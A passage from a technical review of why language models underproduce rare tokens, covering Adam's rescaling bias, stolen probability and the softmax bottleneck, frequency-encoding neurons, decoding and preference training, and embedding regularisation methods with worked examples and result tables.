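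Centring makes training more stable, but it cannot correct a bias against rare tokens, because it leaves the differences between logits unchanged.

### How Adam can leave rare tokens with too little probability

In September 2026, *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* showed that Adam's rescaling can also change the value at which a rare token's logit settles. The paper analyses a single output bias trained with RMSProp, which is Adam without the running average of the gradient.

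Suppose a token appears once in every $N$ batches of $B$ tokens, so that its frequency is $q = 1/(NB)$, and the model gives it the right probability, $p = q$. In a batch without the token, the gradient of its bias is $p$, which lowers the logit slightly. In the batch that contains it, the gradient is $p - 1/B = -(N-1)p$, which raises the logit. Under gradient descent, this one large increase exactly offsets the $N-1$ small decreases, so the logit stays at its correct value.

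RMSProp divides each of these gradients by $\sqrt{v}$, which jumps when the token appears and then decays until the next appearance. It therefore divides the pull by the largest value, and each later push by a smaller value than the one before. The table shows one gap between appearances, with $\beta_2 = 0.95$, for a token that has a frequency of 1.2 in a million and so appears about once in 203 batches of 4,096 tokens.

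| Batches since the token appeared | Gradient, in units of $p$ | $\sqrt{v}$, in units of $p$ | Change in the logit, in units of $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −202 | 45.2 | +4.47 |
| 1 | +1 | 44.0 | −0.02 |
| 50 | +1 | 12.6 | −0.08 |
| 100 | +1 | 3.6 | −0.28 |
| 150 | +1 | 1.4 | −0.72 |
| 200 | +1 | 1.04 | −0.97 |

The 202 pushes add up to about −81, against a single pull of +4.47, so the logit falls and the token's probability $p$ falls with it. As $p$ shrinks, the gradients between appearances shrink too, while the gradient at an appearance stays close to $-1/B$. The squared gradient from the last appearance therefore dominates $v$ for longer, which keeps the pushes small. The logit stops falling once the pushes add up to only −4.47, which cancels the pull. By then, the token has about 3% of the probability it should have.

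For rare tokens, the result depends almost entirely on one number,

$$\kappa = \frac{1-\beta_2}{qB},$$

which is the average gap between appearances divided by the length of the optimiser's memory. The ratio of the resting probability $p^*$ to the true frequency is approximately

$$\frac{p^*}{q} = \frac{\kappa}{2\left(e^{\kappa/2}-1\right)}.$$

The formula follows from how the pushes grow during a gap. After a fraction $s$ of the gap, $\sqrt{v}$ has shrunk to $e^{-\kappa s/2}$ times its starting value, so a push is $e^{\kappa s/2}$ times as large as it was at the start. The average of this factor over the gap is $2(e^{\kappa/2}-1)/\kappa$. The pushes can balance the pull only if the probability is smaller than the frequency by this average factor. The learning rate scales pulls and pushes equally, so lowering it slows the approach to the wrong value but doesn't change that value.

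The next table applies the formula to the same token, with a frequency of 1.2 in a million.

| Tokens per batch | $\beta_2$ | $\kappa$ | Share of the correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.95 | 10.2 | 3% |
| 4,096 | 0.999 | 0.20 | 95% |
| 131,072 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 92% |
| 4 million | 0.95 | 0.01 | over 99% |

With four million tokens per batch, the token appears about five times per batch on average, so $v$ rarely has time to decay between appearances. (The formula assumes less than one appearance per batch, so the last row shows only that the bias is negligible.) At that batch size, $\kappa$ exceeds 1 only for tokens rarer than one in 80 million. With 4,096 tokens per batch and $\beta_2 = 0.95$, it exceeds 1 for every token rarer than about 12 in a million, which is 86% of the vocabulary in the Zipf example. The bias should therefore be small in pretraining with very large batches,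 but it could affect much of the vocabulary in fine-tuning with small ones.

### Tests of the theory

Real tokens arrive at irregular intervals, which makes the bias worse. In a simulation with 5,000 tokens that arrived at random, tokens with $\kappa$ near 5 ended up with about 3% of their correct probability, although the formula predicts 22%. The pushes grow so quickly during a gap that many short gaps can't offset the harm from a few very long ones. For $\kappa$ between about 0.2 and 1, the simulated probabilities were slightly too high. The formula is therefore useful for estimating where the problem begins, but not how large it is. Adding Adam's running average of the gradient made little difference in a test with regular arrivals.

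The artificial-text experiment described earlier tested several optimisers on a small language model with 256 tokens per batch. The table shows the typical probability the model gave rare tokens, relative to their frequency in the training text. The last column gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct ones (zero means they match).

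| Optimiser | Rare-token probability relative to frequency | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum | 80% | 0.094 |
| Coupled Adam, $\beta_2 = 0.95$ | 84% | 0.124 |
| AMSGrad, $\beta_2 = 0.95$ | 87% | 0.124 |
| Adam, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ | 94% | 0.159 |
| AdamW, $\beta_2 = 0.95$ | 11% | 0.183 |
| Adam, $\beta_2 = 0.95$ | 7% | 0.228 |

AMSGrad is a version of Adam that divides by the largest second-moment estimate so far, so its divisor never shrinks during a gap. The 80% under gradient descent reflects unfinished training, so the differences among the top four rows are too small to rank those optimisers on rare tokens. The drop to 7% under Adam with the shorter memory is far larger than those differences, and the formula would have predicted about 20% for these tokens.

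The optimisers that underestimated the probability of rare tokens also had the highest divergence. Rare tokens cannot account for all of that divergence, because Adam with $\beta_2 = 0.999$ gave them nearly the right probability and still fitted the text less well than AMSGrad or Coupled Adam. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, but the experiment kept it constant, which may have left the adaptive methods with extra noise.

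The proof covers only a single bias parameter for a token that occurs at regular intervals, with no momentum and $\epsilon = 0$. In a real output layer, the gradient also depends on the contexts in which the token occurs. A positive $\epsilon$ weakens the effect once $\sqrt{v}$ falls below $\epsilon$. Nobody has yet measured the effect in a large language model or shown that it changes how often such a model writes rare words.

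### Fast learning and a biased resting point

Adam's division by $\sqrt{v}$, where $v$ is a running average of squared gradients, explains both why Adam helps rare tokens in the results of Kunstner and colleagues and why, in theory, it can leave them with too little probability. The effect depends on how much $v$ changes between a token's appearances. If $v$ stays nearly constant, the division enlarges the updates that raise the token's probability and those that lower it by the same factor. This works like a higher learning rate for that token, so it reaches the right probability sooner. If $v$ decays between appearances, the division enlarges the updates that lower the token's probability more than those that raise it, and the token settles at too low a probability.

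Kunstner and colleagues worked almost entirely in the first situation. Many of their experiments used the whole dataset for every step, so every token contributed to every gradient. They trained their GPT-2 model on batches of 524,288 tokens. With a $\beta_2$ of 0.999, the default in the software they used, $\kappa$ would exceed 1 only for tokens rarer than one in 500 million. Their training text was much shorter than 500 million tokens. They also measured how fast the loss fell, not where each token's probability settled.

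The conflict is most extreme in sign descent. It learns rare items quickly in Kunstner and colleagues' examples, where every step uses all the data. With random batches, however, it lowers a token's logit by the full learning rate whenever the token is absent from the batch, and raises it by at most that amount when the token is present. So the logit of any token that appears in fewer than half of the batches keeps falling.

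An optimiser can avoid the bias and keep the faster learning for rare tokens if each token has its own, steady divisor. A higher $\beta_2$, a larger batch and AMSGrad all work this way. Coupled Adam and plain gradient descent also remove the bias, but they give all tokens the same effective learning rate, so rare tokens lose the faster learning. This may partly explain why the 1.3- and 2.6-billion-parameter models did slightly worse with Coupled Adam in the shorter runs and caught up in the longer ones, but only a breakdown of the loss by token frequency could confirm it.

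## Why rare tokens are seldom chosen at generation time

A model can give rare tokens exactly the probability their frequency warrants and still generate too few of them. Training sets the probabilities, but a decoding method then uses them to choose each token, and most decoding methods favour tokens that already have a high probability. A rare token therefore appears mainly in contexts where it ranks at or near the top, and the geometry of the output layer can limit how often it ranks that high.

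### Tokens that can never rank first

Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020), in *Stolen Probability*, showed that some tokens cannot have the highest score in any context. This happens when a token's output embedding lies inside the convex hull of the others, which makes it a weighted average of them. Write it as $w = \sum_i \alpha_i w_i$, where the weights $\alpha_i$ are nonnegative and sum to one. For every hidden state $h$,

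$$w \cdot h = \sum_i \alpha_i\,(w_i \cdot h) \le \max_i\, w_i \cdot h.$$

An average cannot exceed the largest number being averaged, so some other token always scores at least as high. The token's probability can therefore never exceed one half, even when it is clearly the right token in context.

For example, three embeddings could form a triangle, with A at $(4, 0)$, B at $(-2, 3)$ and C at $(-2, -3)$. A fourth, D, lies inside the triangle at $(1, 0)$, and equals half of A plus a quarter each of B and C. The table gives the logits for three hidden states.

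| Hidden state | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | 4 | −2 | −2 | 1 |
| $(-1, 0)$ | −4 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| $(0, 1)$ | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 |

A hidden state that points toward D raises A's logit four times as much as D's. Even the hidden state that maximizes D's probability gives D only 26%, while A gets 37%. If D were at $(3, 3)$, outside the triangle, a long enough hidden state in the direction $(1, 1)$ could bring D's probability as close to 1 as we like.

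Rare tokens are more likely to lie inside the convex hull of the token embeddings because their own embeddings are often short, which places them nearer the middle. Demeter and colleagues give the example of "the United States of America". The context makes the last word nearly certain, but a model with the embedding for "America" inside the hull could not give it a high probability.

They tested two kinds of recurrent language model, the AWD-LSTM and a mixture of softmaxes, on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. A mixture of softmaxes averages the probabilities from several softmax functions. They used an approximate method to find words inside the hull and recorded the highest probability each word reached anywhere in the training text. The table shows the average of these maxima over the top 500 words in each group. The last column comes from a trigram model, which predicts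 a word from counts of three-word sequences and has no embeddings.

| Model | Dimensions | Words not found inside | Words inside | Words inside, trigram model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWD-LSTM | 50 | 44.3% | 0.004% | 20.7% |
| AWD-LSTM | 100 | 89.2% | 0.018% | 15.6% |
| AWD-LSTM | 200 | 99.0% | 0.113% | 12.5% |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 50 | 76.5% | 0.4% | 16.8% |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 100 | 92.9% | 8.6% | 22.6% |
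| Mixture of softmaxes | 200 | 97.3% | 40.0% | 30.9% |

In five of the six cases, the trigram model gave the interior words much higher probabilities than the neural model did, so the preceding words contained the information needed to predict them. Demeter and colleagues then mixed some of the trigram model's predictions into the 100-dimensional mixture of softmaxes in contexts where an interior word was likely. Test perplexity on the interior words fell from 646 to 307, but overall perplexity fell only from 67.4 to 67.0.

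The effect shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. The count of interior words doesn't measure how common the problem is, because Demeter and colleagues set the threshold of their search so that it would label at least 1,000 words as interior. The 40% in the last row is also suspiciously close to the 50% maximum for a truly interior word, so the search probably misclassified some of those words.

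Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, replaced the approximate search with an exact one. A token $t$ can rank first only if some hidden state $h$ satisfies

$$(w_i - w_t) \cdot h + (b_i - b_t) < 0 \quad \text{for every other token } i.$$

Linear programming can determine whether such an $h$ exists. The test also covers output biases, which the hull argument leaves out. (In the triangle, even a small positive bias would let D rank first when the hidden state is zero.)

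In all seven language models tested, including BERT and GPT-2, every token could rank first. Thirteen of the 143 translation models had tokens that could never rank first, and all 13 came from one collection of 32 models with 512-dimensional hidden states. Most affected tokens were single characters or garbled strings. Only two were word stems, "erecti" and most of the Russian word for "preliminary". *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) applied the same code to two more language models and found no tokens that could never rank first.

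The number of dimensions explains much of the difference from the earlier result. In a high-dimensional space, nearly every point in a random set lies on the surface of the set's convex hull. For 10,000 random embeddings with more than about 30 dimensions, Grivas and colleagues expect no unreachable tokens.

Stolen probability is therefore not a general explanation for frequency bias. But the exact test shows only that a suitable hidden state exists, and the network may never produce it. Grivas and colleagues first ran a faster search, which generally needed more steps for rare tokens than for frequent ones. They suspect that hidden states such a search rarely finds may also be hard to reach through training.

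### The softmax bottleneck

Even if every token can rank first, the output layer restricts which combinations of probabilities a model can produce. GPT-2 small computes 50,257 logits from a hidden state with only 768 entries, so it cannot set them independently. In the triangle example, only 12 of the 24 possible orderings of the four tokens can occur.

*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) described this limit in terms of matrix rank. The true log-probabilities form a matrix with one row for each context and one column for each token. Its rank is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a linear combination of the others. A model with $d$-dimensional hidden states produces a matrix of logits with rank at most $d$, and converting the logits to log-probabilities raises the rank by at most one. If the true matrix has a rank above $d + 1$, the model must get the probabilities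 wrong in at least one context.

This limit barely affects the most likely tokens. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, proved that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token in each context almost exactly its correct probability, whatever the size of the vocabulary. For example, if all the embeddings lie on a circle, a long hidden state pointing at one of them gives that token nearly all the probability, and a shorter one gives it less. Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, extended the result to the top $m$ tokens, showing that even a random output layer can give them accurate probabilities for rather large $m$. Any unavoidable errors should therefore fall mainly on less likely tokens, which in most contexts include nearly all the rare ones. The bottleneck could make the probabilities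 of rare tokens inaccurate, but it doesn't follow that they must be too low.

Godey and Artzi argue that the bottleneck does harm mainly during training. The loss has one gradient value per logit, but the output layer compresses these values to the size of the hidden state before they reach the rest of the network. In GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models, the part of the gradient lost in this step was 95% to 99% as long as the whole gradient. The surviving part is larger than these figures suggest because it is perpendicular to the lost part. By Pythagoras's theorem, if the lost part has 98% of the full length, the surviving part has about 20%.

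One experiment measured the effect on learning by training eight models with about 2 billion parameters each. They differed only in the rank of the output layer, which varied from 32 to 4,096. The highest-rank model needed only a sixteenth of the training text to reach the lowest-rank model's final loss.

In one experiment, a model with 576-dimensional hidden states was trained on an artificial language in which every sequence repeats a single token. The model learned the pattern easily with a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, but with 131,072 tokens it failed at every learning rate tried, although its output layer could represent the solution. The failure may be partly due to having fewer examples of each token, because the training text had 41 million tokens in every case. A token therefore occurred about 40,000 times with the small vocabulary and only about 300 times with the large one.

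### How models store token frequency

When the context gives little guidance, a token's overall frequency is a good first guess at its probability, so a model benefits from storing it. GPT-2 has no output biases, but its last normalisation step adds a learned vector $b$ to the hidden state. As *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) points out, this splits each logit in two:

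$$z_i = w_i \cdot h' + w_i \cdot b,$$

where $h'$ is the hidden state before the addition. The second term is the same in every context, so it acts as an output bias.

In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023), Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues found that this term tends to be higher for more frequent words. The rank correlation was 0.78 in GPT-2 small and between 0.43 and 0.70 in the three larger versions. They then removed $b$ from GPT-2 and BERT and had the models predict words in 5,000 web texts. Without $b$, the models gave more probability to rare words and less to common ones. The table shows the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models' average predictions and the word frequencies in their training text, where zero would be a perfect match.

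| Model | With $b$ | Without $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| BERT large | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 xl | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The two largest GPT-2 models hardly changed, so they must store most of their frequency information elsewhere. Llama and other models whose normalisation has no such vector must do the same.

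Kobayashi and colleagues also tested whether weakening $b$ makes generated text more varied. They multiplied $b$ by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and generated text with nucleus sampling, which discards the least likely tokens and is described below. They measured diversity as the share of distinct word sequences, averaged over lengths of one to four words. MAUVE measures how closely a set of generated texts resembles human ones, and its best score is 1.

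| Model | $\lambda$ | Diversity | MAUVE | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 19.4 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.6 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 24.1 |
| GPT-2 small | 0 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 65.9 |
| GPT-2 large | 1 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 12.7 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 12.9 |
| GPT-2 large | 0 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 13.6 |
| GPT-2 xl | 1 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 11.4 |
| GPT-2 xl | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 11.5 |
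| GPT-2 xl | 0 | 0.53 | 0.86 | 12.1 |

In the two larger models, moderately reducing $b$ made the text slightly more varied with almost no loss of quality. In the small model, removing $b$ filled the text with proper names and ungrammatical fragments. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that small models predict rare words too inaccurately for raising their probability to help. The benefit also depended on discarding unlikely tokens. When GPT-2 xl sampled from its full vocabulary, halving $b$ cut its MAUVE score from 0.82 to 0.61.

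Individual neurons also adjust for frequency. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found "token frequency neurons" in the last layer of Pythia and GPT-2 models. These neurons raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, less certain predictions tended to be closer to the overall token frequencies. One neuron brought predictions closer to these frequencies by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues concluded that the model predicts common tokens even more often than their frequency warrants.

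That conclusion does not follow from the neuron alone. A good model, like model B in the earlier comparison, concentrates a rare token's probability in a few contexts and gives it almost none elsewhere. So in a typical context, even a perfect model would have to raise the probabilities of rare tokens to get closer to the overall frequencies.

In *Distributed Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) looked for neurons that matter especially for rare tokens in GPT-2 and Pythia models. They removed the very rarest tokens and classed the remaining ones below the 15th percentile of frequency as rare. They fixed each last-layer neuron at its average activation and measured how much the loss changed. About 1% of the neurons had an unusually large effect on rare tokens, and no such group stood out for common ones. But the measure ignores the direction of each change, so it cannot distinguish neurons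 that help predict rare tokens from neurons that suppress them.

### Decoding methods

Greedy search, the simplest decoding method, takes the most probable token at every step. Beam search, which Ott and colleagues tested in translation, keeps the few most probable partial texts at each step. Both search for a probable text, whereas sampling picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities.

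Several methods modify sampling. One divides every logit by a number $T$, the temperature, before applying the softmax, which changes the probabilities to

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

A temperature below 1 favours likely tokens, and one above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Top-$k$ sampling draws only from the $k$ most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, also called top-$p$, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, such as 0.9, and samples from that set.

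Suppose a model gives a frequent token a probability of 0.6 and each of ten rare tokens 0.04, and these probabilities are exactly right. In 1,000 such contexts, people would use a rare token about 400 times.

| Method | Rare tokens in 1,000 contexts |
|---|---|
| Greedy search | 0 |
| Sampling at temperature 0.5 | 43 |
| Top-3 sampling | 118 |
| Nucleus sampling with a share of 0.9 | 348 |
| Ordinary sampling | 400 |
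| Sampling at temperature 2 | 721 |

A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling. The frequent token gets $0.6^2 = 0.36$ and the ten rare ones together get $10 \times 0.04^2 = 0.016$, so the rare tokens' share drops from 40% to $0.016/0.376$, or about 4%. Nucleus sampling, applied to the original probabilities, keeps the frequent token and eight of the rare ones, which have a total probability of 0.92, so the other two rare tokens cannot appear.

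Beam search can choose one of the rare tokens, but the frequent token is 15 times as probable, so the best continuation after the rare token must be more than 15 times as probable as the best one after the frequent token. That can happen if the rare token starts a fixed phrase and the frequent one could be followed by many different words.

The model's probabilities are perfect in this example, so the decoding method causes the entire shortfall. Decoding methods select tokens by their probability in context, not their overall frequency. If a rare token has a probability of 0.6 in context, greedy search always picks it, and sampling at a low temperature makes it more likely to be chosen. Decoding produces frequency bias because rare tokens are often among the less likely candidates.

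Choosing likely tokens also helps avoid errors. A large vocabulary contains thousands of tokens that do not fit a given context, and sampling will sometimes pick one even if the model gives each a tiny probability. Cutting off the least likely tokens removes many of these errors, along with some good rare words. Developers can also discourage repetition by penalising it in training.

### Testing decoding with Zipf exponents

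If decoding caused most frequency bias, changing the decoding method should visibly change the word frequencies of the output. Ott and colleagues found such a change in translation, where beam search overused frequent words and sampling did not. Meister and Cotterell similarly compared decoding methods for language models that write text without a source sentence. They trained several models on English Wikipedia, generated a million texts with each combination of model and decoding method, and fitted a Zipf exponent to the word frequencies. A higher exponent means that frequency falls faster with rank.

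| Model | Ordinary sampling | Nucleus sampling | Beam sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.199 | 1.204 | 1.199 |
| Convolutional network | 1.201 | 1.205 | 1.200 |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 1.202 | 1.206 | 1.198 |
| Trigram model | 1.198 | 1.201 | 1.260 |

The exponent for the human-written test text is 1.1997, so the neural models match it closely under all three methods. The value of 1.120 in one of the paper's captions, which would mean that every model relies too heavily on common words, is probably a misprint. Meister and Cotterell also measured how far each model's text was from two Zipf curves, one fitted to the model's own text and one fitted to the test text. For the transformer with ordinary sampling, both distances were 0.150. Curves with exponents of 1.20 and 1.12 would differ by several percentage points, so the two distances would be very unlikely to agree this closely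 if the test text's exponent were 1.12.

The exponents are only weak evidence that decoding makes no difference, because the fit depends mostly on common words and ignores which word holds which rank. The trigram model's exponent under ordinary sampling is almost perfect, although its text is incoherent. *Assessing Language Models with Scaling Properties* (2018) found Zipf-like behaviour in every model it examined and concluded that the exponent is a poor indicator of a model's quality.

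Meister and Cotterell compared the cumulative word frequencies of the transformer's text with those of the human test text over the 10,000 most common ranks. The largest gap was 0.4 percentage points with ordinary sampling, 2.9 with nucleus sampling and 2.4 with beam sampling. Ordinary sampling, which uses the model's own probabilities, therefore reproduced the overall frequency curve almost exactly, while the other two methods distorted it slightly. This agrees with the translation results, but the comparison leaves out the rarest words.

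Nucleus sampling can make one statistic of word use worse while improving another, such as the rate at which new words appear as a text gets longer. The number of distinct words grows roughly as a power of the text's length. The exponent was 0.841 for both the human text and the transformer with nucleus sampling, and 0.861 for the transformer with ordinary sampling.

The beam results are weak evidence about beam search as translation systems use it. They come from beam sampling, which draws candidate extensions at random before keeping the most probable ones. The resulting texts were very short, averaging about 13 words compared with 57 in the human text. About 18% of the transformer's words were very common ones such as "that" and "so", compared with 28% in the human text. Many of the outputs may have resembled one of the published samples, "1957 mongolian constitutional assembly election",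 a title with no function words.

### Preference training and word choice

Most chatbots receive further training on human preferences, which changes the probabilities before any decoding method is applied. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to write answers that people would prefer. A penalty discourages it from moving too far from the original model. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the reward does not measure diversity.

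*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows how this can narrow word choice. If people have only a weak preference between two synonyms, the ideal outcome of RLHF is a model that uses one of them nearly all the time. The standard formula for that outcome is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the original probability of answer $y$, $r(y)$ is its reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty.

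Suppose the original model uses a common word 60% of the time and a rarer synonym 40% of the time, and people prefer the common word in 55% of comparisons. In the usual model of preferences, the difference in reward is $\ln(55/45) \approx 0.2$. With $\beta = 0.05$, training multiplies the odds in favour of the common word by $e^{0.2/0.05} \approx 55$, and the rarer word's share falls from 40% to about 1%. If people preferred the rarer word by the same margin, its share would rise to about 97%. Preference training can therefore reduce variety without always favouring frequent words.

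The evidence on actual models is mixed. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) reviews earlier studies and concludes that preference training consistently reduces diversity, including vocabulary diversity. But *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) found that preference training tended to reduce word variety in programming tasks and increase it in creative writing. Word variety is also only an indirect measure of rare-token use, because a text can use many different words without using any rare ones.

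## Correcting embeddings after training and regularising them during training

Several remedies for frequency bias act directly on the embeddings. One corrects the vectors after training, and the others change training so that rare embeddings do not crowd together. Researchers developed most of them between 2017 and 2021 on small models, and usually judged them by average perplexity or BLEU, which are poor measures of performance on rare tokens.

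### Removing the mean and the leading components

The simplest remedy needs no further training. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, studied word vectors from word2vec, GloVe and other methods, and found that all the vectors in a set share a large common part. The mean vector was a sixth to a half as long as the average word vector. Even without the mean, the vectors varied far more along a few directions than along the rest, and a word's position along the top two depended visibly on its frequency. Their method removes both the mean and the leading directions:

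1. Compute the mean $\mu$ of all the vectors and subtract it from each one, which gives $\tilde w_i = w_i - \mu$.
2. Use principal component analysis to find the directions $u_1, \dots, u_D$ along which the centred vectors vary most. A good choice for $D$ is about a hundredth of the number of dimensions, so 3 for vectors with 300 entries.
3. Remove each vector's components along those directions:

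$$w_i' = \tilde w_i - \sum_{k=1}^{D} (u_k \cdot \tilde w_i)\,u_k.$$

The isotropy measure $I(W)$ rose from 0.7 to 0.95 for word2vec and from 0.065 to 0.6 for GloVe. Mu and Viswanath compared the cosine similarity of word pairs with human ratings on seven sets of pairs. The correlation (times 100) rose by an average of 1.7 points over both kinds of vector. On a set of rare words, GloVe's score rose from 46.4 to 52.0, but word2vec's rose only from 53.7 to 54.3. One of the 14 scores fell, from 77.0 to 74.4. Text classifiers given the processed vectors did better in 34 of 40 comparisons.

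None of these tests involved the output layer of a text generator, where the two operations have different effects. Subtracting the mean embedding shifts every token's logit by the same amount, so it changes no prediction unless weight tying also applies it to the input embeddings. Removing a leading direction $u$ lowers token $i$'s logit by $(u \cdot \tilde w_i)(u \cdot h)$, which differs between tokens, so the probabilities change.

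Suppose a frequent token has a component of 2 along $u$, a rare token has −1, and the hidden state has 1.5. Removing $u$ lowers the frequent token's logit by 3 and raises the rare token's by 1.5, so the odds of the rare token against the frequent one rise by a factor of $e^{4.5} \approx 90$. If $u$ mainly encodes frequency, removing it deletes information the model needs. GPT-2 small wrote much worse text when Kobayashi and colleagues removed frequency information stored elsewhere in the model.

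### Cosine regularisation

Gao and colleagues tried to prevent the narrow cone during training by penalising the cosine similarity between every pair of tokens. With $\hat w_i = w_i / \lVert w_i \rVert$ for the direction of an embedding, their loss is

$$L + \frac{\gamma}{V^2} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \ne i} \hat w_i \cdot \hat w_j,$$

where $L$ is the cross-entropy loss and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. For their vocabulary of 37,000 tokens, the sum runs over more than a billion pairs, but there is a shortcut:

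$$\sum_{i} \sum_{j \ne i} \hat w_i \cdot \hat w_j = \Big\lVert \sum_i \hat w_i \Big\rVert^2 - V.$$

The computer only has to add up 37,000 unit vectors and take the length of the result.

As the shortcut shows, the penalty depends only on the sum of the directions, so it reaches its minimum whenever they cancel out. Two equally large, tight clusters of tokens pointing in opposite directions would minimise it, even though the embeddings would lie along a single line. Cosine regularisation therefore centres the directions but does not otherwise spread them out. In an untied model, adding the same vector to every output embedding could achieve most of that centring without changing any prediction.

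The penalty affects rare tokens more than frequent ones, relative to the cross-entropy loss. Its gradient for an embedding depends on the embedding's length and direction but not on the token's frequency, whereas the cross-entropy gradient is smaller for rarer tokens.

Gao and colleagues trained the AWD-LSTM, a recurrent model, with the penalty and reported a test perplexity of 64.1 on WikiText-2, compared with a published 65.8 without it. For German–English translation, they trained the baseline themselves, and BLEU rose from 31.0 to 31.9 with the penalty.

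The gain in language modelling nearly vanished when Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling*, made the comparison fairer by training all the models with the same version of PyTorch, the software library used in the experiments. Switching to a newer version had cut one model's test perplexity from 56.18 to 54.94, a larger change than any penalty produced in their tests. The table gives their test perplexities, including those for their own Laplacian penalty.

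| Text and model | No penalty | Cosine penalty | Laplacian penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank, AWD-LSTM | 57.27 | 57.18 | 56.44 |
| Penn Treebank, mixture of softmaxes | 54.64 | 54.73 | 54.38 |
| WikiText-2, AWD-LSTM | 64.30 | 64.13 | 64.46 |
| WikiText-2, mixture of softmaxes | 61.75 | 61.48 | 61.28 |

They got a perplexity of 64.13 for the AWD-LSTM with the cosine penalty on WikiText-2, almost exactly the result of Gao and colleagues. But their baseline scored 64.30, while Gao and colleagues used a baseline of 65.8. Most of the 1.7-point gain that Gao and colleagues reported therefore came from comparing a new run with an old published score.

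### Why the cosine penalty cannot stop an escape

Zhang and colleagues also found a theoretical weakness. As Gao and colleagues had shown, the embedding of a token that never occurs can grow without limit along an escape direction, one that has a negative dot product with every hidden state. With the cosine penalty, the loss for such an embedding $w$ becomes

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \ln\left(e^{h_i \cdot w} + C_i\right) + \hat w \cdot c,$$

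where $c$ is proportional to the sum of the other tokens' directions. The second term depends on the direction of $w$ but not on its length. Once $w$ points in an escape direction, making it longer lowers the first term and leaves the second unchanged, so the embedding still goes to infinity.

The penalty may even encourage the escape. It favours the direction opposite to $c$, the sum of the other tokens' embeddings. Training pulls those embeddings towards the hidden states, so the opposite direction is likely to point away from the hidden states.

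A second theorem gives a condition under which the best embedding must lie in an escape direction. For a large vocabulary, the condition is roughly that the token's average probability exceeds $4\gamma/V$. Zhang and colleagues report that many low-frequency words in their trained models met this condition, but few of the rarest words can have met it. Average probabilities sum to one, so with $\gamma = 1$ at most a quarter of the vocabulary can exceed $4/V$. In the Zipf example with 50,000 tokens, only the 1,100 most frequent tokens would exceed it if average probabilities matched frequencies. The first argument does not need this condition and is enough to show that the penalty does not rule out an escape.

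Their alternative, Laplacian regularisation, pulls together tokens that occur in similar contexts:

$$L + \frac{\lambda}{2V^2} \sum_i \sum_j s_{ij}\, \lVert w_i - w_j \rVert^2.$$

The weight $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the hidden states from which the model predicts the two tokens. If all the weights are positive, an embedding cannot go to infinity alone, because its distance from the others would make the penalty infinite.

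This penalty has the opposite weakness. Almost all the weights were positive, so it almost always pulls tokens together, and it is lowest when every token has the same embedding. Training failed to converge at $\lambda = 1$. Shifting all the embeddings by the same vector leaves the distances between them unchanged, so the penalty does not act directly on the cone either. To save computation, Zhang and colleagues also applied it only to the tokens being predicted in the current batch, so it seldom includes very rare tokens and would hardly ever include one that never occurs, which is the case the proof covers.

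In the table, the Laplacian penalty lowered perplexity in three of the four cases, by 0.26 to 0.83, and raised it slightly in the fourth. Zhang and colleagues did not report losses by token frequency. They concluded that their method reduces the crowding but does not fully solve it.

### Controlling how far embeddings spread in each direction

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Neural Language Generation with Spectrum Control*, set a target for every direction, not just for the mean. Their method writes the embedding matrix as

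$$W = U \Sigma V^\top,$$

where $U$ and $V$ have perpendicular columns of length 1. (This $V$ is a matrix, not the vocabulary size.) The diagonal entries of $\Sigma$, the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, measure how far the embeddings extend along each of $d$ perpendicular directions. In a crowded vocabulary, the first is much larger than the rest. Training adjusts the three matrices separately, with penalties that keep the columns of $U$ and $V$ perpendicular, and adds the term

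$$\lambda \sum_{k=1}^{d} \left(\sigma_k - c\,k^{-\gamma}\right)^2.$$

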